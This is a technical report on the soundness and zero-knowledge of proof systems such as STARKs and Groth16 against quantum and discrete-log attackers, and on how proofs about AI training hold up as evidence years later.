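The search for lucky challenges is a more realistic worry. RISC Zero is a system that proves ordinary programs ran correctly. Its *Cryptographic Security Model* lists the main STARK prover as quantum-safe, with 96 bits of security. If 96 bits means that each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, Grover's algorithm would find a successful one in about 2⁴⁸ attempts.

At one microsecond per attempt, which is unrealistically fast, the search would take one machine about nine years, or ten thousand machines about a month. The first quantum computers able to break elliptic curves would be far too weak for this attack. An inspector who needs a proof to stay convincing for decades should still ask for more than 96 bits. At 128 bits, the same search would take one machine more than half a million years.

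### The proximity-gap conjectures

The number of queries depends on how much of a bad list must be wrong. In the toy example, half of the starting points exposed the cheat. In general, the designers choose a threshold δ, and the test must reject any list that differs from every low-degree list in more than a fraction δ of its positions. A higher threshold makes each query more likely to expose a bad list, so the test needs fewer queries. But the threshold is safe only if a list far from every low-degree list nearly always folds to another such list.

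Suppose the extended list is four times as long as the trace. Mathematicians have proved that folding is safe for δ up to about 1/2, but many projects assumed that it was safe almost up to 3/4. Under that assumption, a bad list survives each query with probability of about 1/4 instead of 1/2, so 64 queries reduce a cheating prover's chance of success to about 2⁻¹²⁸. With the proven threshold, the same reduction takes 128 queries.

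In November 2025, three papers disproved this assumption within about a week. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refuted several versions of it, including those behind FRI and two newer tests, STIR and WHIR. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simpler counterexample. Near the upper limit, a mixture of two lists can be close to a low-degree list for many random challenges even though it is not close for all of them. The number of these challenges grows exponentially in the inverse of the distance to the limit.

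The practical effect was small. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, calculates that moving to the nearest parameters not known to be unsafe increases proof size and checking time by at most 2–3%, which would mean one or two extra queries in the example above. Moving to proven parameters doubles proof size and checking time. The prover's running time hardly changes in either case, because it depends mainly on how far the prover extends the trace.

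Nobody yet knows whether the test is safe for parameters between the proven ones and the disproved ones. Mohnblatt reports that settling this is as hard as an open problem in coding theory, which is to determine how many errors a message can contain before the list of possible originals becomes too long. The survey *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews what a prize for solving these problems would require. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invites people to use their own AI agents to work on one example, with a public leaderboard for the best soundness bound that a proof checker has confirmed.

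RISC Zero's 96 bits of security depend on a related conjecture, that the best known attack on STARKs is the best possible one. Researchers have since described attacks on the simplified "toy problem" behind this conjecture for parameters near the theoretical limit. A developer that wants its proofs to last could avoid relying on the conjecture by using parameters whose security has been proven, since an inspector can easily handle a proof twice the size. Blockchains are more sensitive to proof size, but the Ethereum Foundation has also moved towards provable security. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the Foundation aims to reach 128 provable bits by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes.

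### Security proofs against quantum provers

Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner proved in 2019 that the standard way of building STARK-like proofs is sound in the quantum random oracle model. In this model, the hash function is a perfectly random table, and the attacker may look up many entries in superposition. If the underlying interactive protocol lets a cheater through with probability at most ε in each round, an attacker making t lookups succeeds with probability at most about

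t²ε + t³/2²⁵⁶

for a 256-bit hash. The first term corresponds to a Grover search for lucky challenges, and the second to a search for collisions. Spooner, in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for Arithmetic Circuits*, describes several such systems as unconditionally secure in this model. Block and colleagues showed in 2023 that FRI has the round-by-round soundness that the theorem requires.

Other results replace the random table with a real hash function. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves Kilian's interactive argument secure against quantum attackers when the hash is "collapsing", a quantum version of collision resistance. Such hashes exist if the learning-with-errors problem is hard for quantum computers. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an interactive relative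 of today's STARKs. Deployed STARKs are not interactive, so the evidence for them still rests on the random-table model.

These theorems also do not cover mistakes in the software. In October 2026 EconoTimes, in *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw*, reported an error in SP1, another system for proving that programs ran correctly. A malicious prover could misstate the dimensions of a block of data and possibly get an invalid computation accepted. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) described how an AI auditor had found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a similar system. The library let a malicious prover forge the result of any pairing check, although OpenVM's proof system was sound. For the next few years, errors like these are probably a greater threat to an inspector than quantum attacks on hashes.

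### Adding zero-knowledge to a STARK

The STARK described so far is not zero-knowledge. A verifier who starts one query at 3 sees f(3) = 2 and f(12) = 14. Of the eight possible starting numbers, only 3 gives these two values, so a single query reveals the secret.

*A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs* (Haböck and Al Kindi, 2024) observes that papers about STARKs mostly concentrate on soundness and leave zero-knowledge to the reader. Haböck and Al Kindi think people oversimplify the problem because it looks simple. They found gaps in Haböck's own earlier summary of FRI and in three software projects, Plonky2, RISC Zero and Triton, which have since fixed theirs.

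#### Masks on the trace

The prover can hide the trace in the same way as PLONK, by adding a random multiple of the polynomial that is zero at every row. In the toy example it would use

f(X) + (r₀ + r₁X)(X⁴ − 1).

If r₀ = 1 and r₁ = 2, the verifier sees the value 1 at the point 3 and the value 8 at the point 12. A developer whose secret was 12 would have shown the same values with r₀ = 15 and r₁ = 3. For every possible secret, exactly one choice of the random numbers produces these two values.

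A real proof reveals more values, so it needs a longer mask. Haböck and Al Kindi work out how many random coefficients each column of the trace needs. In a common version of the protocol the number is

2d(e·m + s) + s,

where s is the number of FRI queries and m is the number of points outside the list. Each of those outside points counts e times, because it comes from a larger number system in which one element consists of e ordinary ones. The factor 2 is there because the rules compare neighbouring rows. The prover also splits q into d pieces, and seeing every piece at one point is equivalent to seeing q at d points.

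With d = 2, e = 4, one outside point and 100 queries, the mask needs 516 coefficients, about 0.05% of the length of a million-row trace.

#### A mask for the folding

These masks are not enough, because the prover eventually publishes a fully folded polynomial. As a simplified example, suppose FRI folded the masked trace polynomial itself, again with the challenges 2 and 5. The original f folds to 15 and the mask folds to 5(Z − 1), where Z stands for X⁴. The verifier receives the sum, 10 + 5Z, and can set Z = 1 to remove the mask and read 15. If the developer's secret had been 12, the verifier would have read 6 instead, so the verifier has learned something about the secret.

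Folding shortens the mask along with the trace, and the mask remains a multiple of a known polynomial. To keep the folded lists from leaking information, the prover can commit to one more polynomial, chosen uniformly at random and as long as the combined list, and add it to that list before the first fold. The sum is then uniformly random apart from the positions the verifier opens, so the folded lists reveal nothing beyond those positions. The proof remains sound because the random polynomial also has low degree and the prover must commit to it before learning the weights for combining the lists.

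Haböck and Al Kindi prove that, with both kinds of mask, the underlying protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge against an honest verifier, meaning one that chooses its challenges at random. That is enough here because the challenges come from a hash, not from the inspector. They estimate that masking multiplies the arithmetic by about 1 + 4/(3 log₂ n) for a trace of n rows, an increase of just under 7% for a million rows. The amount of hashing stays about the same.

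#### Salted leaves

The prover also has to salt each leaf of its Merkle trees, for the same reason that a developer has to salt records it hashes separately. Without salts, a verifier could recover a neighbouring leaf that holds a single 31-bit number by trying all two billion possibilities, and so learn more values than the masks allow for. In the toy tree, where each leaf has only 17 possible values, the verifier could work out all eight values and reconstruct the whole trace.

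### Why the hiding depends on the hash

In the random-table model, the hash of a salted leaf reveals nothing to an attacker who has not looked up that exact salt. An attacker with unlimited computing power who made 2¹⁰⁰ ordinary lookups would find a given 256-bit salt with probability at most 2⁻¹⁵⁶. The guarantee in this model is therefore statistical, as long as the number of lookups is limited.

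A real hash function is a public program, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can run it on every possible input. For each value that a leaf might contain, the attacker could try all 2²⁵⁶ salts and check whether any produces the published hash. If the function behaves like a random one, the attacker can rule out about 37% of the wrong values because no salt matches them. It could repeat this for millions of leaves and combine the results with what it knows about the polynomials. Longer salts would probably give every value almost the same number of matches, but nobody has proved this for functions such as SHA-256. With a real hash, a STARK's zero-knowledge is therefore only computational.

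A quantum computer is far weaker than this unlimited attacker, since it could not feasibly find even one 256-bit salt. The remaining risk is that someone discovers a weakness in the hash function, which could expose the secrets in a stored STARK but not those in a correctly masked Groth16 proof.

Researchers have found practical collisions for the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody can feasibly invert either. Collisions threaten soundness, while recovering a salted leaf is closer to inversion. If a STARK's hash function weakened, this would therefore probably put the soundness of new proofs at risk before it exposed the secrets behind old ones.

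Atapoor, Delpech de Saint Guilhem and Al Kindi (2024), in *STARK-based Signatures from the RPO Permutation*, build digital signatures from a zero-knowledge STARK. The signer proves knowledge of a secret input to a hash-like function. If the proof leaked that input, others could forge the signer's signatures. Their security argument also uses the random oracle model.

### The four systems side by side

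| System | Soundness against a discrete-log attacker | Zero-knowledge | What the zero-knowledge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Fails for every statement under the attacked reference string | Perfect | Fresh random masks and a valid reference string |
| PLONK with KZG | Fails for every circuit that fits the string | Statistical | All masks, including those on the pieces of the quotient, and a τ that is not a gate's point |
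| Halo 2 | Fails, although there is no trapdoor | Perfect or statistical, according to Zcash's developers | Fresh random terms in the commitments |
| STARK | Holds if the hash resists collisions and the proof has enough queries | None without masks; with them, statistical in the random oracle model and computational with a real hash | Masks on the trace, a mask for the folding, and salted leaves |

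The table assumes that the inspector checks the proof from the system named in each row. With STARKs this is often not the case.

### A STARK inside a Groth16 proof

Storing and checking a STARK on a blockchain is expensive, so projects often compress it. The prover makes a STARK, then makes a Groth16 proof that it knows a STARK that the verifier would accept. The blockchain checks only the much shorter Groth16 proof.

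Soundness depends on the check that the verifier actually runs. An attacker who has the Groth16 trapdoor can forge the outer proof without making a STARK. RISC Zero accordingly marks its two STARK layers as quantum-safe and its Groth16 layer as not. The outer circuit is the same STARK verifier for every program, and RISC Zero's *Trusted setup ceremony* describes the single ceremony that produced the circuit's reference string. An attacker who recovered that one trapdoor could therefore forge a result for any program.

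Forging this kind of proof may not require a quantum computer. On December 6, 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso warned that BN254 (called alt_bn128 in the estimates of quantum attacks), the curve that both RISC Zero and SP1 use for their outer layer, "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers". Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers the curve vulnerable to today's computers. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), Drake thinks well-resourced adversaries could carry out attacks, although the coverage describes no actual attack. The warning concerns forgery, and correctly masked Groth16 proofs on BN254 still hide their witnesses.

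ProveKit advises anyone worried about quantum attackers to check the inner, hash-based proof directly. An AI inspector can easily do this on a laptop, since the proof is only a few hundred kilobytes. But the developer must first make sure that the inner proof is zero-knowledge. Succinct's *Security Model*, the documentation for SP1, states that SP1's individual STARK proofs are not currently zero-knowledge, whereas its Groth16 and PLONK layers are. A developer using SP1 can therefore give the inspector a proof that is sound against quantum attackers or one that hides the training data, but not one that does both. Sending both proofs would not help, because the inner one would still leak information about the data.

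The October flaw in SP1 also affected this route, because it arose when users gave the inner proofs directly to SP1's own verifier. An inspector who skips the outer layer depends on code that blockchain users may rarely run.

RISC Zero describes its system as perfectly zero-knowledge with default settings. For the STARK layers, that description fits the interactive protocol, but hashing reduces the guarantee to a computational one. A developer whose STARKs are not zero-knowledge could also make a second STARK, with all the masks and salts, to prove that the developer knows a valid first STARK. Only the second STARK has to hide anything, because the inspector never sees the first.

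## What an old proof is worth once forgery is possible

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can forge new pairing-based proofs, but this does not make older ones false. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the investment firm a16z crypto, made this argument in the firm's December 2025 article *Quantum computing and blockchains*. He wrote that if a proof was made before a capable quantum computer existed, its statement is definitely true, even if the proof system relies on elliptic curves. He also wrote that a digital signature that demonstrably predates such a computer cannot be a forgery.

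For a proof about training, the argument needs three premises:

- The proof existed by a known date.
- On that date nobody could compute discrete logarithms in the curve's groups, even in secret.
- The commitments in the statement still bind, so a later reader can match the proof to actual weights and data.

### A proof from 2027 in a dispute in 2036

Suppose the developer makes a Groth16 proof in 2027 that its dataset contains no banned records. The first capable quantum computer starts running in 2033, and in 2036 a dispute about the dataset reaches a court.

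The inspector checked the proof in 2027 and logged the result with a hash of the file. The inspector never needs to repeat the check, even after a quantum computer can forge such proofs in 2033.

The court sees the file for the first time in 2036. The verifier will accept the proof, but by then this shows very little. A Groth16 proof contains no date, and someone with the trapdoor could have made it the week before. Examining the proof's three curve points would not help, because the perfect zero-knowledge that protects the developer's secrets also prevents the court from telling a forgery from a real proof.

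Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much a proof's date matters. Suppose the court initially considers the developer equally likely to have complied or cheated, and that a compliant developer would certainly have a proof. If a cheating developer had only a 2% chance of being able to forge one in 2027, a proof from that year raises the probability of compliance from 50% to about 98%. If the file could date from 2036, when a cheating developer might have a 90% chance of obtaining the trapdoor, the probability rises only to about 53%.

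In the 2026 report *Post-Quantum Risk in Deployed Zero-Knowledge Architectures*, the Swiss cryptologist Andreas Renz calls the court's problem retroactive trust erosion. According to PostQuantum, Renz distinguishes this from forward forgery, in which a verifier that still takes the old kind of proof accepts new forgeries. An inspector can prevent forward forgery by refusing pairing-based proofs in time. Marin Ivezic, who writes PostQuantum, adds that accepting both old and new formats for a while helps only before the break, because afterwards a cheat can use the old format.

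Ivezic thinks that, on a working blockchain, retroactive erosion is a narrower problem than it sounds, because the order of the blocks shows when the network accepted a proof. The problem is most serious for stored records that have no such evidence of timing, and a regulator's folder of proof files could easily lack it.

Renz calls the whole threat "collect now, forge later", after the "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks on encrypted files. Ivezic objects that an attacker has nothing to collect, since the verification keys, verifier code and proofs on a blockchain are already public, and prefers "trust now, forge later". The objection applies at least as well to proofs about training, even if the developer sends them to the inspector privately, because a forger needs the public reference string but no old proofs.

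### Timestamps and signed receipts

The developer can establish the date of its proof by publishing a hash of the file in 2027, in a newspaper or in a transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain, where each block contains a hash of the previous one. In 2036 the court can hash the file again, find the same value in a block from 2027, and conclude that the file existed by then, give or take a few hours.

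To backdate a forgery, an attacker would have to find one that matches a hash already published in 2027, which is infeasible even with a quantum computer. Otherwise, the attacker would have to replace the old block and every block built on it, about 470,000 blocks at one every ten minutes. Thaler considers the proof-of-work behind these blocks far less exposed to quantum computers than Bitcoin's signatures, because it relies on hashing. A thief who forged signatures could steal the coins in the old transaction, but could not change the hash recorded there.

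The hash should cover the statement as well as the proof. In Groth16, the verifier computes P by multiplying each public input by a constant and adding the results. Honest users see these constants only as curve points, but an attacker who has recovered the trapdoor knows them as numbers. Suppose that, modulo 101,

P = 2 + 3x + 5y,

where x and y are the developer's two commitments. The original values x = 1 and y = 3 give P = 20, but so do x = 11 and y = 98. If the developer had timestamped only the three points of the proof, an attacker could choose a new x, solve for y, and attach a genuinely old proof to a new statement.

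The developer also has to keep the exact proof file. Anyone can turn a Groth16 proof into another valid proof of the same statement, but the new proof has a different hash, so the original's date doesn't apply to it.

A signed receipt is another way to preserve what the inspector learned. The inspector signs a record of which proof it checked, against which statement, with which software version, and when. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature would be useless, because by 2036 an attacker could compute the inspector's signing key and write a receipt dated 2027. The inspector could instead use SLH-DSA, a standardised signature scheme built from hash functions, which Ethereum IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape* lists among the quantum-safe options. Thaler calls hash-based schemes the most conservative choice. Standardised hash-based signatures take at least 7 or 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes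 for an elliptic-curve signature. The extra size is a serious problem for a blockchain but hardly matters for one receipt.

A receipt shows that somebody checked the proof, but the court has to trust the inspector about the date. An inspector who colluded with the developer could sign a receipt in 2036 and date it 2027. Timestamping the receipt prevents this.

In this example, the developer has until 2033 to timestamp its proof from 2027. A timestamp from 2032 would still show that the proof existed before anyone could have forged it, but one from 2034 would show only that the file existed when forgery was already possible. Nobody will know the deadline in advance, so the developer should get the timestamp the day it makes the proof.

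A developer that missed the deadline may be able to prove the same statement again with a STARK, provided that its commitments are hashes and it has kept the weights, the data and the random strings. The court can then rely on the new proof without knowing anything about 2027, but the developer has to pay for a second proof.

### Breaks that nobody announced

A timestamp shows when a file existed, but not whether anyone could have forged a proof at the time. The example assumes that the first machine capable of forgery appeared in 2033, but a real court would know only when the public found out about one. If someone had been running a machine secretly since 2031, a proof dated 2032 would be suspect, while one from 2027 would still predate the machine by four years. Older proofs are therefore better evidence than those made shortly before the public found out.

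Babbush and colleagues expect quantum computing projects to publish less as they get closer to a capable machine. They warn that a public attack on a 32-bit curve might be followed so soon by one on a 256-bit curve that it would come too late to serve as a warning. In 2025, Thaler called a capable machine highly unlikely in the 2020s and ambitious even within ten years, but that was before the much smaller hardware estimates of 2026. On either view, a court would be fairly safe relying on a proof dated 2027. A secret machine would discredit the proof only if the developer, or someone willing to help the developer, had access to the machine's results.

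The premise must also cover mathematical discoveries that need no quantum computer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect the US government's quantum-resistant standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

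The statement names no algorithm, and The Rupture Brief notes that it leaves open whether the findings affect elliptic curves. It therefore does not show that anyone can compute discrete logarithms, only that a few people can know about a mathematical weakness for months before the public does. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, so the value of an old proof depends on when somebody first knew how to use one, and a court might be unable to find that out.

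### Old commitments in new disputes

An attacker who can compute discrete logs can open an old Pedersen commitment as different data (see the section on soundness). This does not invalidate a proof about the commitment that was dated before the attack was possible. In 2027 the developer could not have known two ways to open the commitment, so the clean dataset in the proof was the only one it could have revealed at the time.

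Suppose a court has to settle a dispute that the old proof does not cover, such as one about a record that regulators added to the banned list in 2030. The court orders the developer to open its commitment, but the developer can now open it to a dataset without the record. A timestamp on the commitment would not help, because the old and new datasets both match the same curve point. With a hash commitment, the developer would have to produce the original data or admit that it could not.

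### Google's proof about a hidden circuit

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues published a Groth16 proof about a way to break elliptic curves, which makes it a good test case. It states that they have a quantum circuit that adds points on the curve secp256k1 with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A second proof covers a version with fewer gates and more qubits. The public sees only a SHA-256 hash of each circuit.

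To make the proof, the team ran a program that simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. The program derived the inputs from the circuit, so the team could not pick easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covers only point addition. The full attack performs 28 such additions and other steps, and readers have to rely on published methods for the rest.

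Babbush and colleagues note the irony that a large enough quantum computer could forge their proof. They consider it sound because no such machine exists yet. By 2036, trust in the proof would have to depend on when it was made. That date should be easy to establish, since they published the proof openly and many people have copies, and its hash commitment would still bind. The remaining doubt comes from the Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254, the curve the proof relies on, but this would matter only if someone could already attack the curve in March.

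The circuit should stay hidden even if proofs can be forged. An attacker who recovered the trapdoor could forge a proof that it had a circuit with half as many qubits, but the old proof would still be equally consistent with every circuit that satisfied its statement. The hash would only let someone who already had the exact file confirm that it was the right one. But Schrottenloher's open design showed that competitors did not need the file.

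#### A forgery without a quantum computer

The proof failed much sooner for a different reason. In April Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a proof that Google's original verification code accepted and that seemed to describe a better circuit:

| | Google, fewest qubits | Google, fewest gates | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
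| Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 0 |
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

Trail of Bits had found two errors in Google's program. The program did not check that each operation in the circuit file had a valid type code. With certain invalid codes, it carried out a Toffoli gate but skipped the instruction that counted it, so almost six million gates became zero. (Trail of Bits could have stated a more believable number.)

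The program also failed to check that a gate's output qubit was different from its inputs. A Toffoli gate replaces its target qubit c with c XOR (a AND b). If all three are the same qubit q, the result is q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0. A real quantum gate must be reversible, so it cannot erase a qubit this way. Without this check, the forger could use ordinary irreversible logic, which needs far less space.

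This forgery satisfies all three premises of the argument for old proofs. It has a known date in April 2026, nobody is known to have had a capable quantum computer then, and its commitment is a SHA-256 hash. Yet the claim it appears to prove about a quantum circuit is false. So the argument needs a fourth premise, that the program behind the proof checks what people think it checks. Thaler considers software errors a bigger problem at present than quantum computers.

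If someone finds an error in the program in 2030, the "accepted" entry in the inspector's 2027 log also becomes much weaker evidence, and the old file may not show whether the developer exploited the error. Trail of Bits says nobody can cryptographically distinguish its proof from one about a genuine improvement.

PostQuantum, following Renz, recommends deciding in advance whether a proof must be valid under the current verifier or only under the one in use when the prover made it. Google fixed the program, and the revised paper contains new proofs under a new key. Checking old proofs with the old verifier would still accept the forgery, because it has the same verification key as Google's original proofs. Checking them with the current verifier would reject both the forgery and the originals.

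The March date does not automatically carry over to the replacement proofs, because the revised paper also computes the circuits' hashes differently. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are unchanged, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the circuits. A developer that had to replace a proof about training could avoid this problem by keeping the same commitments.

### How long each guarantee has to last

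Pappu gives the usual reason for preferring that secrecy, rather than soundness, survive unlimited computing power. Soundness only has to hold while the prover and verifier are interacting, whereas a secret can leak at any later time. This reasoning fits the inspector of 2027 well but the court poorly, because the court only starts dealing with an undated proof in 2036.

Arun, Bonneau and Clark, in *Short-lived zero-knowledge proofs and signatures*, make proofs expire on purpose. After a set period anyone can forge one, so a proof convinces only people who received it before then. They build these proofs from verifiable delay functions, which take a long time to compute, even with many machines, but little time to check. This suits a prover who does not want a proof used as evidence years later. For a developer that needs to show past compliance, a timestamp from before the expiry would keep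 the proof usable as evidence.

Pappu also describes a case in which the usual preference may be wrong. The prover is a large corporation that might be able to break a computational assumption sooner than expected, and the verifier is an average user who can't. Soundness against unlimited computing power could then be the better choice, and with it the parties would not have to replace the reference string periodically. But the user could keep the proof and sell it to a rival corporation powerful enough to extract the secret.

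## Which assumptions existing proof-of-training systems rest on

Since 2023, researchers have published systems for proving facts about training. Several of the main ones rely on elliptic-curve commitments, so a developer who could compute discrete logarithms could use them to prove false claims. At least one relies on hash functions instead and does not have this weakness. Some systems' proofs cover the whole training run, while those of one of the newest cover only the finished model's score on a test.

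### Proofs of the training run

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition of a proof of training. The prover must show that it has a model matching one public commitment and a dataset matching another, and that a declared algorithm produced the model from the dataset. The paper's system handles logistic regression, a simple model that weighs a record's features to choose between two answers. For 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, training took about one second, while the prover needed about an hour for checks on the data and just under nine minutes for the phase that involves both the data and the model. Garg and colleagues did not time a third, preparatory phase, which the prover can complete before it has the data.

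Neural networks are harder because their training consists of many steps of gradient descent. In each step, the developer runs the network on a batch of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proves these steps recursively. Each new proof covers the latest step and confirms the proof of the steps before it, so the proof does not grow as training continues. The February 2024 preprint reported 22 minutes of proving per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with ten million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes, citing the version published later in 2024.

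*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves many steps together instead. Its prover needed less than a second per step on a network of similar size. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which proves training one batch at a time and then lets outsiders audit the result. An outsider sends a function, such as a test for copyrighted images, and the developer publishes the output and a proof that it ran the function on the committed data and weights. A copyright audit of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108 in computing. These prototypes ran on different hardware and models, so the figures mainly show what was feasible at the time.

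More recent work extends the approach to other kinds of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning a small part of a language model. Its proof should fail if the developer uses a forbidden record, skips an update or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes a proof that a developer trained a regression model correctly and that every record came from a set that a bank had authorised.

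### Proofs about the finished model

A developer can follow the declared algorithm and still influence the result by trying many random seeds and keeping the model it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds and found that a cheater could flip up to 13.4% of confident predictions this way. ZkAudit makes such cheating harder by taking the order of the training data from public randomness or from a hash of the data commitments. Tan and colleagues object to hashing the commitments because the developer can change the random strings inside them until it gets a result it likes.

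Some systems prove that the model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, without proving how the developer trained it. This works when the training loss has a single lowest point. With a standard penalty of strength λ on large weights, the model's distance from that point is at most the length of the loss's gradient divided by λ. For example, if the gradient has length 0.001 and λ is 0.25, the model is within 0.004 of the optimum. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also proves a property of a model relative to a committed dataset without requiring particular training steps.

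zkLLMPoT leaves the training data out of the proof altogether. It works as follows:

1. The inspector chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The inspector picks sequences of text and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

By default, the score measures how well the model predicts each next token. The inspector can also ask for the score on a single suspicious document, since an unusually good prediction suggests that the model memorised it. But the proof does not show how the developer trained the model or what else was in the dataset.

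Proofs that leave out the training steps are feasible for much larger models. For a 512-token sequence, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings of the main operations on synthetic data, so they estimate the time for those operations, not for a complete proof about a real model. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138–206 seconds, once per model.

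### Where a sumcheck depends on its commitment

Kaizen, zkDL and zkLLMPoT all use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Sumcheck suits neural networks because they mostly multiply inputs by weights and add the results. The interactive protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, except at the last step, where the prover has to open a commitment.

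Suppose a layer has public inputs 3 and 5 and secret weights 2 and 7, so its output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41. Working modulo 101 again, the prover draws a straight line through the inputs, x(t) = 3 + 2t, and another through the weights, w(t) = 2 + 5t. Setting t = 0 gives the first input and weight, and t = 1 gives the second. The prover sends the product

g(t) = x(t)·w(t) = 6 + 19t + 10t².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 35 = 41. It then picks a random t, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 242 ≡ 40. The prover opens its commitment to show that w(4) = 22. The verifier computes x(4) = 11 itself and accepts because 11 × 22 ≡ 40.

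A developer that wants to claim an output of 42 could send 6 + 20t + 10t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. At t = 4 this polynomial gives 44, so the developer has to show that w(4) = 4. The true value of w(4) is 22, so a binding commitment would reveal that the claim is false.

But suppose the commitment is the Pedersen commitment 2G₀ + 7G₁ + 50H, and the developer has found that G₀ = 6H. The developer can then pretend that the weights are 8 and 7, for which w(4) = 4, by lowering the random number from 50 to 14. The commitment is still the same point, because 8 × 6 + 14 = 2 × 6 + 50. Weights of 8 and 7 would give an output of 59, but the verifier never finds out, because the developer chose them after seeing t. This one discrete logarithm lets the developer fake almost any such opening, however many weights the commitment covers.

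### What a discrete-log attacker could forge

zkDL and zkLLMPoT both use Pedersen commitments on the curve BLS12-381. They arrange the numbers in a table and commit to it row by row, a layout called Hyrax.

In zkDL, only these commitments connect one layer's output to the next layer's input. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU does not fit the algebra of sumcheck, so the prover commits to extra values, including the sign of each number, and proves the layers separately. A developer that could open the commitments to different values could make each layer look correct while the whole computation was false.

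Liang and colleagues bound a cheater's chance of success at about 2⁻¹²⁷. The bound adds less than 2⁻²⁰⁹ for the errors of the sumchecks and related tests, about 2⁻¹²⁸ for the opening proofs, and about 2⁻¹²⁸ for the chance of computing a discrete logarithm. For an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms, the last term is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

ZkAudit commits to the data and weights with hashes, which would remain binding against a quantum attacker. It generates its proofs with the halo2 software, mainly using KZG commitments, so anyone who recovered the trapdoor could forge them. All audit functions share one reference string, so the same trapdoor would work for every one of them. The software can also use Halo 2's inner-product commitments, which need no setup ceremony but are equally vulnerable to quantum attack. A cheating developer would need to forge the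 proof of only one training step, because at that step it could replace the honestly trained weights with any others.

Once quantum attackers could forge proofs, a ZkAudit user could keep the old commitments and make new, hash-based proofs about them, as long as the commitments' hash function remained secure. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest Poseidon as one option for that function. A zkDL user would also have to replace the commitments before forgery became possible.

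The provenance system for banks combines sumcheck with KZG commitments, so its proofs of correct training would also fail against a quantum computer. Other designs leave the choice of proof system or commitment scheme open. *ZKBoost* defines its security in terms of any suitable proof and commitment schemes, and Tan and colleagues allow most existing zero-knowledge systems, including Groth16. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* likewise makes its soundness depend on the binding of its commitments and the soundness of its proof system. Two implementations of the same design could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist quantum attack.

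#### Who can check the proof later

In zkDL, the inspector sends random challenges during the proof. The transcript would not convince a court even today, because the developer and the inspector could have made up the challenges together. Confidential-DPproof, an interactive system for proving that training protected the privacy of individual records, has the same limitation. Liang and colleagues report that it took about 100 hours on features from a small image dataset, with the inspector online throughout.

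ZkAudit's proofs are non-interactive, so anyone can check them later. They also need the timestamps described in the previous section. The zkLLMPoT paper describes its proofs as transferable, but in the protocol it specifies, the inspector sends challenges. Anyone checking a zkLLMPoT proof later would also need evidence that the inspector picked the text after the developer committed to the weights.

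### Why zkLLMPoT commits before the challenge

If the developer knew the inspector's text in advance, it could train a special model to score well on it. Committing first is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the commitment is binding.

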